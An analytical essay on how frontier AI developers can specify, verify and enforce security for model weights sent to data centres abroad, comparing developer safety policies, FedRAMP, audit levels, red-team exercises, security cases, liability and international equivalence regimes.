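Until 2026, Anthropic's security policy required the company to protect a model's weights to a matching standard if the model passed a certain level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, but didn't lower any existing protection. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace.

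That argument has some force for training a new model. It is much weaker for a transfer, because a developer that refuses to send weights to a poorly protected site still has its model and can usually offer remote access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, recommends that developers protect against stronger attackers as their models become more capable. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should guard against theft by individuals and small teams. If it could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, the developer should also consider well-resourced groups. If it automates AI research, the developer should guard against groups backed by the leading states.

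Anthropic recommends that developers have "a strong argument" that stolen weights would not make the attackers it lists much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers may choose how to achieve this. But for both of the higher thresholds, Anthropic expects security roughly in line with SL4, one level below the grade meant to stop the most capable states. SL4 may therefore be too low for the strongest attackers on Anthropic's list.

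Anthropic adds that organisations under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. A developer that rents space from a competitor should be careful with this exception, because a regime that binds the competitor's management may not stop an administrator who works there from taking a bribe.

Anthropic's own plan is more modest than its recommendations. For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic intends to keep protection at least as strong as ASL-3, the safeguards it introduced in 2025. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work, but doesn't promise to reach SL4.

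Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also uses RAND's levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for several kinds of misuse, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead requires models with "High" capability to have safeguards that the company judges sufficient. For security, it lists types of controls, such as access management and supply-chain checks.

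An operator that receives weights from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has to follow the developer's security policy only if the contract requires it. Even then, a clause that requires the operator to match "the developer's security policy" would be a poor one, because the developer can change the policy at any time.

### How specific the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

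Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers wanted companies to set pairs of indicators, so that when a measure of danger reaches one value, a measure of protection must reach another. For weights, the pair might be a score on a test of cyber skills and a maximum output rate.

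The scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. They also depend on the researchers' judgement, and Anthropic's score predates the rewrite of its policy.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further, arguing that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify the right tests and safeguards in advance. This argument is reasonable for unknown future abilities but less convincing for security, because a developer already knows the file size of its model weights and can calculate how long it would take to transfer a copy out.

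The scores matter more now that legislators have begun to rely on these policies. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and vague promises are hard to break, so the law may give developers a reason to promise less.

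### FedRAMP moves from controls to indicators

FedRAMP used to approve cloud services mainly by checking them against lists of controls. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* lists 156 controls for FedRAMP's Low baseline, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, all taken from SP 800-53. A cloud company wrote a long security plan explaining how it met each control in its baseline.

FedRAMP (2026) released new rules on 24 June that took effect on 4 July. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that a path called 20x will replace the older Rev5 path. Reviewers will look at the outcomes of a company's security decisions, and the company's plans are "not particularly relevant". Under 20x, companies report against Key Security Indicators instead of working through a list of controls.

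Not all of the indicators are results, however. One in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a company to keep reviewing how effective its security training is. That is a management-based requirement, because a company could comply by reviewing its training every month, even if it found the training ineffective each time. A result would be, for example, the share of employees who report a fake phishing email within an hour.

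FedRAMP also replaced the level names Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D, and the old High baseline now falls under Class D. "High" was not a measure of resistance to attack. In an earlier proposal, FedRAMP warned that certification levels indicate only how much assessment material agencies can examine, not how secure a service is overall.

### How a citation goes out of date

In January 2025, BIS cited the FedRAMP High baseline in its security conditions for model weights. If a developer had copied that clause into a five-year contract the same month, the parties could read it in at least three ways by 2027.

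The operator might have to meet the baseline in force when it signed the contract. That requirement is clear, but the baseline will describe old technology by the end of the contract, and assessors will gradually stop working with it.

The clause might instead refer to whatever has replaced High. FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set in the SP 800-53 controls and now expects companies to choose their own. It also no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive enough to need encryption certified under FIPS 140. An operator could therefore relax some of its protection without the developer's agreement and still satisfy the clause.

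The clause might instead require a certificate, such as FedRAMP Class D. According to Elevate Consult, Class D is so far available only through Rev5. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications from 11 June 2027, though existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. Unless FedRAMP opens a 20x route to Class D in time, a new operator could not get the certificate.

The newer indicators also go out of date. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) dates from June 2025 and already carries a notice that it is outdated. The training indicator in the 2026 set gained eight related SP 800-53 controls on 13 October, less than four months after its launch.

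The SL5 Standard has a similar but less direct problem. The planned full version would build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information, which incorporate FedRAMP High. A change in FedRAMP could therefore alter what the SL5 Standard requires, even if the standard's own text stayed the same.

Citing a standard is still sensible because it saves writing 400 controls from scratch. The contract should give the version and date, copy out the few values that matter, and name the person who decides what replaces the standard when it expires. It should also describe the attacker and the required result in its own words. Then, if the standard disappears, the operator loses a convenient way to show compliance but still has the same duty to the developer.

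### The standards compared

| Standard | Attacker it names | Result it demands | Choice of other means | Does it bind a recipient of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer decides, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders | 25 objectives, with no output rate or chance of theft | Yes, with a written justification | Only through a contract with the developer |
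| SL5 Standard | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Theft takes unacceptably long, but each organisation sets the limit | For some controls, but rarely for buildings | Only if a contract adopts it |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | From small teams to groups backed by leading states | A strong argument that theft would not make catastrophe much more likely | Yes | Only through a contract |
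| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Those behind RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Security roughly in line with the RAND level | Yes | Only through a contract |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No fixed class | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | Yes | Only through a contract |
| FedRAMP 20x | None | Indicators, some of which are really management duties | Yes, more than under Rev5 | Only if it seeks certification or a contract requires it |

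None of these standards combines a fixed definition of the attacker, a measurable limit on theft and freedom to choose the security measures. A transfer agreement can borrow its definition of the attacker from the SL5 Standard, which has the clearest one but prescribes much of the building's design. The EU Code has the best terms for allowing alternative measures, and the agreement can borrow those too, although the Code lets the developer choose which attacker to defend against. The parties will have to calculate the output rate and response times themselves, because no standard in the table supplies figures that fit their model and site.

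## How can anyone check that the result has been achieved?

The example specification requires the allied data centre to resist 100 specialists from a foreign intelligence service and keep its total output below 3.2 kilobytes a second. A tester can check the output limit in an afternoon. But the specialists may never attack, so the developer has to judge from indirect evidence whether they would fail.

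### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists the evidence a developer can ask for, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What happens | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The operator signs a statement that it complies | Who is responsible if the statement is false | Anything the operator doesn't know or won't admit |
| Document audit | An auditor compares plans, contracts and logs with the requirement | Gaps on paper | Differences between the documents and what staff do |
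| Technical inspection | Testers try out the equipment on site | Whether a limit or lock works that day | Equipment they didn't test, and later changes |
| Continuous measurement | Sensors and software report all year | Whether a limit has held since the last visit | Routes without a sensor, and false readings |
| Exercise | A hired team plays the specified attacker | Whether the defences work together | Attacks the team didn't or couldn't try |

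Self-declaration has a poor record. Mitch and colleagues, who compared US security regimes for RAND, report that the health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient data. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread noncompliance. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Some of the false declarations were probably honest mistakes, since small health-care providers told auditors they lacked the expertise to assess their own risks.

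AI developers have made few promises even to audit themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' published safety policies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit.

How much an audit adds depends on its depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks and largely accept what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months interviewing staff and examining samples of records, so they can catch a company that doesn't follow its own procedures, but they still assume it isn't deliberately deceiving them. The same limits would apply to audits of an operator.

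The third level gives auditors years of access and the authority to examine anything. The fourth is meant to detect active deception through surprise inspections, several independent teams and laboratory tests that destroy samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was feasible yet, but thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if investment began soon. For now, an audit can expose carelessness but may well miss deliberate deception. If the specification counts the operator's management among the attackers, the developer shouldn't rely on an audit to rule out an attack by management.

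Technical inspectors can measure things that auditors only read about, but they rarely have time to test everything. Suppose five of a data centre's 500 servers have a setting that exposes the weights. An inspector who picks 50 servers at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. Software can check every server, but only for faults it is designed to detect. Mitch and colleagues cite a study which found that some of the scanners that assess companies handling payment cards missed known flaws. As a result, companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

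An inspection's findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want each audit to list the conditions its findings depend on, and the findings to lapse when any of those conditions changes. For a transfer, the list might include the gateway's software version and the company that maintains the servers.

Continuous measurement shows when such a change happens. The developer could receive output readings and fresh attestations every hour, ideally from equipment that the operator's administrators can't alter. *AI Security Priorities* also points to the US nuclear regulator, which has full-time inspectors at every reactor site. A resident inspector could notice a propped-open door that no sensor covers, but few developers could afford one at every site.

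### What a clean record proves

An exercise that succeeds is very strong evidence, because the team has found a way in. An exercise that fails is much weaker. If attackers had a 26% chance of success each time, ten attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten independent exercises without a breach are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%. For *n* exercises, the formula is:

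highest compatible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Exercises without a breach | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The example specification allows a 5% chance of theft in any year by attackers who have a year and $10 million. To demonstrate this directly, the operator would need 59 full rehearsals without a breach. These rehearsals would take 5,900 person-years and cost $590 million, which is in the range of what a leading model costs to train.

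If one attack succeeded, the operator would need 93 rehearsals, with no second breach, to support the same claim. In practice, the operator would repair the weakness, so the earlier results would no longer describe exactly the same facility.

The formula also assumes that the exercises are independent. Ten exercises by the same team are closer to one exercise repeated, because the team brings the same skills and tools each time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign intelligence service has a method that no hired team knows. A thousand exercises without a breach would not lower that probability. Hiring different teams helps, but they learn from the same conferences and buy many of the same tools.

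Operators may prepare for exercises too, as some nuclear plants did by adding guards. The team also has to obey the law. It can offer an employee a fake bribe with the operator's permission, but it can't threaten the employee's family or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part.

### Imitating a leading state

*AI Security Priorities* reports that commercial teams can generally imitate criminal groups and some capable intelligence agencies, often at high cost. It says no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

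One difference is time. Mitch and colleagues found from the websites of several commercial providers that a typical engagement lasts two to three months. A team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months on a single government agency. OC5 operations can last several years.

A team can make up for some of this with a head start. *AI Security Priorities* suggests giving the team an insider's login, access that simulates an unknown software flaw, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. It then doesn't have to spend years obtaining what a state might already have.

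The example specification suits this approach because it gives the attackers these advantages from the first day. One team could work with a cooperating administrator and try to copy the weights from memory. Another could spend 30 minutes with an identical server in a laboratory, and a third could intercept a courier's package and keep it for 48 hours. Each test takes days or weeks, so the operator can repeat it with different teams. At least one exercise should let a team combine its advantages freely, because a real attacker may connect two weaknesses that look harmless on their own.

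The target should be a dummy file of random numbers, the same size as the weights and stored in the same way. Otherwise a successful exercise would put a usable copy of the model on the testers' computers.

Operators can also make an exercise too easy to pass. According to *AI Security Priorities*, organisations often give the attacking team too few resources or forbid the attacks most likely to work. It recommends that a specification for exercises state the team's budget and person-years of expertise, and permit tactics such as malware and deceiving staff. The agreement should fix these terms before the operator hires a team.

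### The security case

No single test can show that the specified attacker would fail, so the operator has to combine many partial results in a written argument called a security case. The operator divides the main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use the same method, which they call a safety case.

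For key custody, the claim might be that the attackers can't obtain a usable key even if they already have the sealed file. A fragment of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No copy of the key exists outside the key device and approved servers | A witnessed record of the key's creation, and failed attempts to export it | An unrecorded backup |
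| One dishonest employee can't make the device release the key | A refused request with too few approvals, and a list of everyone who can change the approval rule | An administrator who can change the rule alone |
| The device releases the key only to an approved server | Refused requests from a server with altered software and from one that replayed an old attestation | A stolen signing key from the chip maker |
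| An attacker with 30 minutes alone with that server can't extract the key | None yet | Published attacks on similar chips |

The case would fail even if the first three rows were all sound, because the attackers need only one route. The operator has to test the server in its enclosure, add a stronger enclosure, or admit that it doesn't meet the specification.

Small doubts can add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of four claims and the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

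The method's weakness is that the people who write the case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. An operator with no known thefts could easily make the same assumption about its security. The column on what would defeat each claim partly corrects for this, provided someone other than the operator helps fill it in.

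### What RAND learned from other industries

Evidence helps only if someone has the authority and staff to act on it. Mitch and colleagues studied how US regimes handle this, drawing partly on 17 interviews from early 2025. They count seven regimes, but their table lists eight, covering nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electric grid, classified contracts, defence contractors' networks, cloud services, health data and payment cards.

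They identify four elements that every regime needs, and describe what happened when one was weak:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The electricity industry's own standards body lacked the power to enforce its rules until Congress provided it in 2005, and some companies didn't fully follow them.
- **Security requirements.** The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than ten years, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.
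- **Verification.** Without independent checks, even well-meaning organisations failed to meet their obligations.
- **Enforcement.** Regulators mostly used penalties as a threat, and first gave organisations a chance to correct their failures.

For frontier AI, Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches and rate the security each would achieve:

| Approach | Who has to comply | Who checks | Main sanctions | Rating |
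|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | Fines, suspension, publicity | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that supply US agencies | Accredited private assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low |
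| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Each company, with optional government help | None | Low |

Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach for every situation. They think government enforcement may be necessary if policymakers believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and they expect it to cost the industry the most. If the danger is more moderate, one of the lighter approaches may be enough.

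The ratings are reasoned judgements. Too little public data exists on how secure regulated organisations are, so the researchers could not establish which regime works best. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers and looked mainly at the United States.

All four approaches apply to developers, and none directly covers a foreign operator that receives weights. Authorisation for federal use is the closest match for a transfer, because the operator accepts the rules in return for something it wants. A developer can do the same without a new law by making access to the model conditional on passing each assessment. This works only as long as the operator wants the model enough to accept the inspections.

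### Choosing and paying the assessor

If the operator chooses and pays the assessor, it can hire the most lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay assessors. In a transfer, the developer could choose the assessor and include the fee in the price of the model. But the developer also profits from the deal, so for the most capable models the developer's government should approve the choice.

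Giving advice is another source of conflicts of interest for auditors. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in many regimes help organisations fix their weaknesses, which improves security. But *AI Security Priorities* recommends keeping auditing separate from advice, because an assessor who designed a defence has a reason to approve it. The operator can get both advice and an independent test by using one firm to help it prepare and another to test the result, and by changing the second firm every few years.

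Many of the experts who call for more assessment could gain from it. They include the Irregular employees who helped to write *AI Security Priorities*, and contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* from organisations that test AI models. This doesn't make their recommendations wrong, but they have less reason to emphasise how little an exercise proves when it finds no problems.

A government team is better at imitating a state attacker. Some US teams plan their attacks with classified intelligence about foreign agencies, and CISA and the National Security Agency already test some private companies for free. But CISA's team shrank in early 2025, and Mitch and colleagues report chronic staff shortages. They also expect some AI developers to refuse government testing, for fear of exposing trade secrets or attracting more regulation. A foreign operator would have another reason to refuse a team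 with links to another country's intelligence services.

Private assessors would need security clearance to use the same intelligence, and few people with that clearance understand both AI systems and state espionage. Other regulators have struggled with simpler work. The US office that enforces health-data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60 to oversee more than a million organisations.

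Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit AI auditors and a body that supervises them and can withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. A developer that can't rely on such a programme has to examine the assessor's people, methods and past work itself. It could also plant a few harmless faults in a test system and see how many the assessor finds.

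The assessor's report needs protection because it may describe how to get to the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full version for executives and some regulators and a redacted one for everyone else. For a transfer, the developer needs to know at once which claims failed and how serious each failure is. The detailed steps for reaching the weights can stay on an isolated computer at the facility until the operator has fixed the weakness. An operator may classify too much of its system as secret, so the agreement should let a cleared assessor examine anything that could affect the weights.

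### After a failure

A failed test and a theft need different responses. The agreement could set them out in advance:

| What happened | What the operator does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor finds missing records | Corrects them within 90 days | Checks the correction |
| Testers find a route to the weights, with no sign that anyone has used it | Disconnects the model and closes the route | Has the same testers try again before service resumes |
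| An alarm suggests that someone has reached the weights | Reports it within an hour and preserves the evidence | Withdraws its keys and permission to run the model |
| Investigators confirm that a copy has left | Cooperates with the investigation | Warns its government and suspends further transfers |

The government-enforced regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident after discovering it. If the output limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second still works, a thief can take less than 1% of the necessary data in that time. But a thief who has bypassed the limit and can use a 10-gigabit link can take a full terabyte in 13 minutes. The alarms should therefore go to the developer automatically, so that it doesn't have to wait for the operator to decide whether an incident is serious.

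Repair deadlines also vary. *AI Security Priorities* suggests two weeks for urgent weaknesses, while the regime in the RAND study allows 30 days for critical ones. Either is too long to leave the weights in a facility with a known way in. The deadline matters much less if the operator shuts the model down before the repair.

Withdrawing the keys can stop a thief who has only the encrypted file, and shutting down the servers can interrupt a theft in progress. Neither step affects unencrypted weights on a machine outside the facility. A court can order a known company to delete its copy, but a foreign intelligence service won't obey. The developer can only try to limit the harm, for example by helping software makers fix flaws that the stolen model could find.

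Severe consequences may also discourage reporting, because an operator that expects to lose the model whenever it reports an alarm has a reason to call the alarm false. The agreement should therefore treat prompt reports leniently and concealment harshly. It should also protect employees who contact the developer directly, since they may be the only people who know about an incident.

### Liability and prior approval

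A developer could make the operator pay for any theft instead of inspecting it in advance. The operator could then choose its own defences, and nobody would need to review plans for facilities that are never attacked. This approach works well for many ordinary accidents, where the victim notices the damage and can usually identify who caused it.

Suppose a theft would cost $500 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $25 million a year, so a defence that prevents the theft for $10 million is worth buying. But the operator pays only if someone discovers the theft and proves where the copy came from. If that happens in one theft out of five, the operator's expected cost is $5 million a year, and it saves money by leaving the defence out. If the operator would also go bankrupt after losing $50 million, its expected cost falls to $500,000.

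Insurance can cover a larger claim, and an insurer may require its own inspections. The developer can also slightly change each site's copy of the weights, so that a stolen copy, if recovered, can be traced to the site it came from. But a careful thief might erase these changes, and a state that uses the model in secret may never let anyone recover a copy.

Fines have similar limitations. The regime in the RAND study starts them at $10 million for the worst violations, with a suggested cap of 2% of annual revenue. Under that cap, an operator with revenue of $100 million would pay at most $2 million, far less than the weights are worth.

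Approval in advance also has drawbacks. Assessors may approve a weak facility, and slow reviews can lead people to bypass the process. Some US agencies used uncertified cloud services because the government took so long to authorise new ones. A developer that makes every customer wait two years may face pressure from its own sales staff to grant exceptions.

For closed weights, approval before transfer should still take priority over liability, because compensation can't recover a stolen copy. Liability is most useful for problems an assessor can't easily see, such as a false statement or a hidden incident. The approval should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if one of its listed conditions changes. The operator then has to produce fresh evidence to keep running the model, and the developer can withdraw the keys without proving that something has gone wrong.

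## How can operators in different countries be held to the same result?

A developer that has approved one data centre will soon have to assess another in a country with different laws, suppliers and certificates. Requiring the second operator to copy the first may not work, because the second may be unable to buy the same equipment, and that equipment may not protect the weights as well there.

### What counts as equivalent

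Two facilities are equivalent for a transfer if they can withstand the attackers in the same threat specification, they achieve the same required result, and the evidence would make a careful assessor about equally confident in each.

Operators can reach the same result with different measures, and requiring identical ones wouldn't guarantee it. Suppose two data centres install the same door, which takes ten minutes to break and sets off an alarm at the first blow. Guards reach one site in six minutes and the other in 15, so they arrive before a thief gets through the door at only the first site. The second site could match the first by fitting a door that takes 20 minutes to break.

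The evidence has to be comparable too. If mock attackers fail in all ten attempts at one site and all three at the other, the formula in the previous section shows that the results are compatible with attack success rates of up to 26% at the first site and 63% at the second.

Equivalence is also different from recognition, which is a decision to accept someone else's finding without repeating the work. A government may recognise a foreign certificate because it has checked how the foreign laboratory works, or because it wants good relations with the country that issued it. A facility can also be as safe as an approved one without anybody recognising it.

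### Product certificates stop well below state attackers

The Common Criteria are an international method for testing the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept certificates that other members issue. The method has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly a laboratory has examined the product.

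Until 2014, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. They then lowered the general limit to EAL2, with an exception for products tested against requirements the members had written together. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that in 2012 all members expected these shared requirements to make results more repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the EAL2 limit.

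At EAL2, the laboratory looks for weaknesses that an attacker with "basic" potential could exploit. Such an attacker is far less capable than the intelligence service in the example specification. If a European key-storage device has an EAL4 certificate with extra tests against highly capable attackers, the general rule requires a member outside Europe to recognise only the part up to EAL2. The member may refuse even that if it wants the device to protect classified information.

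France and Germany recognise each other's results for a quicker kind of test, in which evaluators have a fixed time to examine a product. The *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, is based on the participants' trust in each other's technical judgement and commits them to keep discussing their methods. A fixed time would also help in testing the security of model weights, because a developer could at least be sure that testers in both countries had put in the same effort.

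The United States and Canada go further by running a single programme for testing encryption products. Independent laboratories test the products, and the programme reviews each result. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the programme has validated more than 5,000 products, and federal agencies in both countries can rely on its certificates. Because the two countries share one certificate, neither has to decide whether the other's is good enough. The programme covers sensitive government information but not classified information.

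The US side of the programme also shows how far official recognition can differ from actual protection. For federal agencies, NIST treats encryption from a product without a certificate as no protection. This would apply even to a European device with the same design as a certified one and better tests, until it had been through the programme. The rule is sensible for an agency that buys thousands of devices and can't examine each one, but a developer with 20 sites can examine the evidence behind a certificate.

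### Treaties on classified information

The treaties under which governments regularly share secrets are a closer parallel to a transfer of weights, because the sender can't take a secret back. In one such agreement (European Union, 2007), the European Union and the United States each promised to protect the other's classified information in a manner "at least equivalent" to the protection the other gave it.

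The agreement contains many of the terms that a transfer of weights would need. Before any information moves, the security authorities must agree that the recipient can protect it. The recipient can't use it for another purpose or pass it to a contractor without the sender's written consent, and must report and investigate any suspected loss. Each side must also tell the other about changes in its laws that could affect protection.

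But even here, equivalence is incomplete. The lowest EU classification has no American counterpart. For electronic transmission, the agreement requires encryption that meets the sender's own rules instead of relying on equivalence. Security staff from each side "may be permitted" to visit the other, which falls short of a right to inspect. If the two sides disagree, they can only consult each other. Either can leave the agreement with 90 days' notice, although information already sent stays protected.

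Such agreements don't oblige anyone to share information, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A sender that stops trusting the recipient can stop sending information. Developers of AI models can likewise stop sending weights, but in both cases this does not protect what they have already sent.

The EU needed American rockets to launch some of its Galileo navigation satellites, which contain classified equipment, so it made a treaty with the United States, published on EUR-Lex, to protect the equipment and related information while the satellites were on foreign soil. Press reports in 2024 said that European staff would have constant access to the satellites at the launch site and the first chance to collect the debris if a launch failed. Keeping the owner's staff beside the equipment is strong protection, but they may have to stay for years at a data centre that holds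 model weights, compared with weeks for a launch campaign.

### What the Schrems II ruling compared

EU law allows companies to send personal data to another country if that country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to the United States in Schrems II and struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which thousands of American companies had certified that they followed EU privacy principles.

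The court based its ruling on what US intelligence agencies could lawfully do, not on Facebook's security, because even a company with perfect locks and encryption could have had to hand over the data. One US surveillance law set no clear limits on collecting foreigners' communications. A presidential order let agencies tap undersea cables without court review. Europeans could not enforce their rights in American courts, and the court held that an ombudsperson in the State Department was no substitute for a judge.

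The court allowed transfers based on contracts, but it pointed out that a contract can't bind a government that hasn't signed it. The sender must therefore examine the law of the destination, add safeguards if that law is inadequate, and stop the transfer if no safeguard is enough. Costello (2020), a law lecturer, complained that the ruling left the "practical function and form" of those safeguards "to the reader's imagination".

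The EU's privacy regulators filled much of that gap in joint guidance in 2021. They accepted encryption where the recipient only stores the data and the keys stay in Europe. But where a foreign cloud company has to process unencrypted data and its government's powers go too far, they could not think of any technical measure that would work. The same problem arises when a foreign operator runs a model, because the weights have to be decrypted for use.

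The "essentially equivalent" test is too lenient for weights because EU law allows government access that is necessary, proportionate and open to challenge in court. A right to sue afterwards would help a developer little, since the government would already have the weights. The test is also too broad, because it covers a whole country's law when the developer needs to know about one building.

The Irish court that referred the case had asked whether to compare US practice with EU law or with what EU countries' own intelligence services do. The answer was EU law, which set a fixed standard. A developer should likewise compare both operators with the written specification. If it compares a foreign operator with its own data centre instead, the foreign operator can pass with any weakness that data centre has.

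Findings about a country's law can also be overturned suddenly. The EU's highest court has struck down two data agreements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) explains that the third, from 2023, depends partly on a White House executive order, which a president can change more easily than a law. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations now use this agreement and that an appeal against it is pending. Officials on both sides are confident that the agreement will survive.

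When a recipient of personal data says it can no longer comply, the standard contract requires it to return or destroy the data. Nobody could confirm from abroad that a recipient of model weights had returned or destroyed them. The agreement should therefore let the developer stop the model as soon as a relevant law changes, before a court has ruled on the change.

### Who can enforce what

The developer and the two governments can use several instruments to bind an operator abroad, and each leaves a different party to enforce it.

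| Instrument | Who can act against the operator | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that follow the weights | The developer | Withdraw keys, withhold new models, claim damages |
| Conditions in an export licence | The sending country's government | Revoke the licence, refuse chips, prosecute anyone within its reach |
| Arrangement between governments | The host government, under its own law | Inspect, fine or close the facility |
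| Mutual recognition of assessors | The body that accredits the assessor | Withdraw the assessor's status, which leaves the operator without a valid report |
| Shared international standard | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Nothing by itself |

A contract should require the operator to impose the same terms on everyone it hires who could reach the weights, including the landlord and the maintenance company. The developer would usually choose arbitration over a foreign court, because more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 convention. But arbitration can easily take a year, and the award is normally money. Withdrawing the keys is the contract's most useful sanction because it takes minutes.

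Licence conditions can reach further, because the United States claims authority over its technology wherever it goes. The National Law Review describes a US rule of January 2026 that allows some sales of advanced chips to China if the parties make nine certifications. In one, cloud companies promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on those chips. American officials can't enter a Chinese data centre to check, but they can refuse the next shipment. No standing US rule currently requires a licence for the weights themselves, so officials have no licence to attach such a condition to.

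Of the instruments listed, only an arrangement between governments obliges police and courts in the operator's country to help. BIS relied on such arrangements in its conditions for data centres, which it has since withdrawn. Under those conditions, some foreign operators could lose their status if either government ended the arrangement.

The United Arab Emirates shows how such an arrangement can work for chips. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a more trusted export category, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that advanced chips could go without a licence only to government agencies and approved companies. The approved companies included eight large American firms. The Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 had approval for 270 days, after which they had to become "U.S. companies" or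 apply again. Holland & Knight report that the November rule kept an exception for preapproved recipients.

Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* links the approvals to a 2025 agreement in which the Emirates promised matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Officials consider an applicant's compliance record, but evidently they also consider money and military ties. Turning a foreign operator into an American one also avoids the problem of equivalence, because the operator then comes under US law, although its building and most of its staff remain in the Gulf.

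Recognising assessors is less ambitious than recognising certificates, because the sending country accepts that a foreign laboratory is competent to do a particular test but still decides what the result means. Laboratory accreditation bodies around the world already have such an arrangement and check one another's work. BIS instead accepted only assessors that were accredited by the US FedRAMP programme and had already certified a cloud service at its High level. This probably made the reports more consistent, but a country with good testers of its own would have had to bring in American ones.

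A shared standard would save everyone from negotiating from scratch. Companies almost everywhere can get certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for information security, but the certificate only confirms that they manage their security risks in an organised way. It doesn't describe an attacker or show that one would fail. A standard for weights would have to define the attackers and the tests, which are the parts governments are least likely to agree on.

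### Two operators compared

Suppose a developer wants to send the same one-terabyte model to two companies, one in an EU country and one in a Gulf monarchy. Both must meet the example specification for an allied data centre, with its 100 specialists from a foreign intelligence service.

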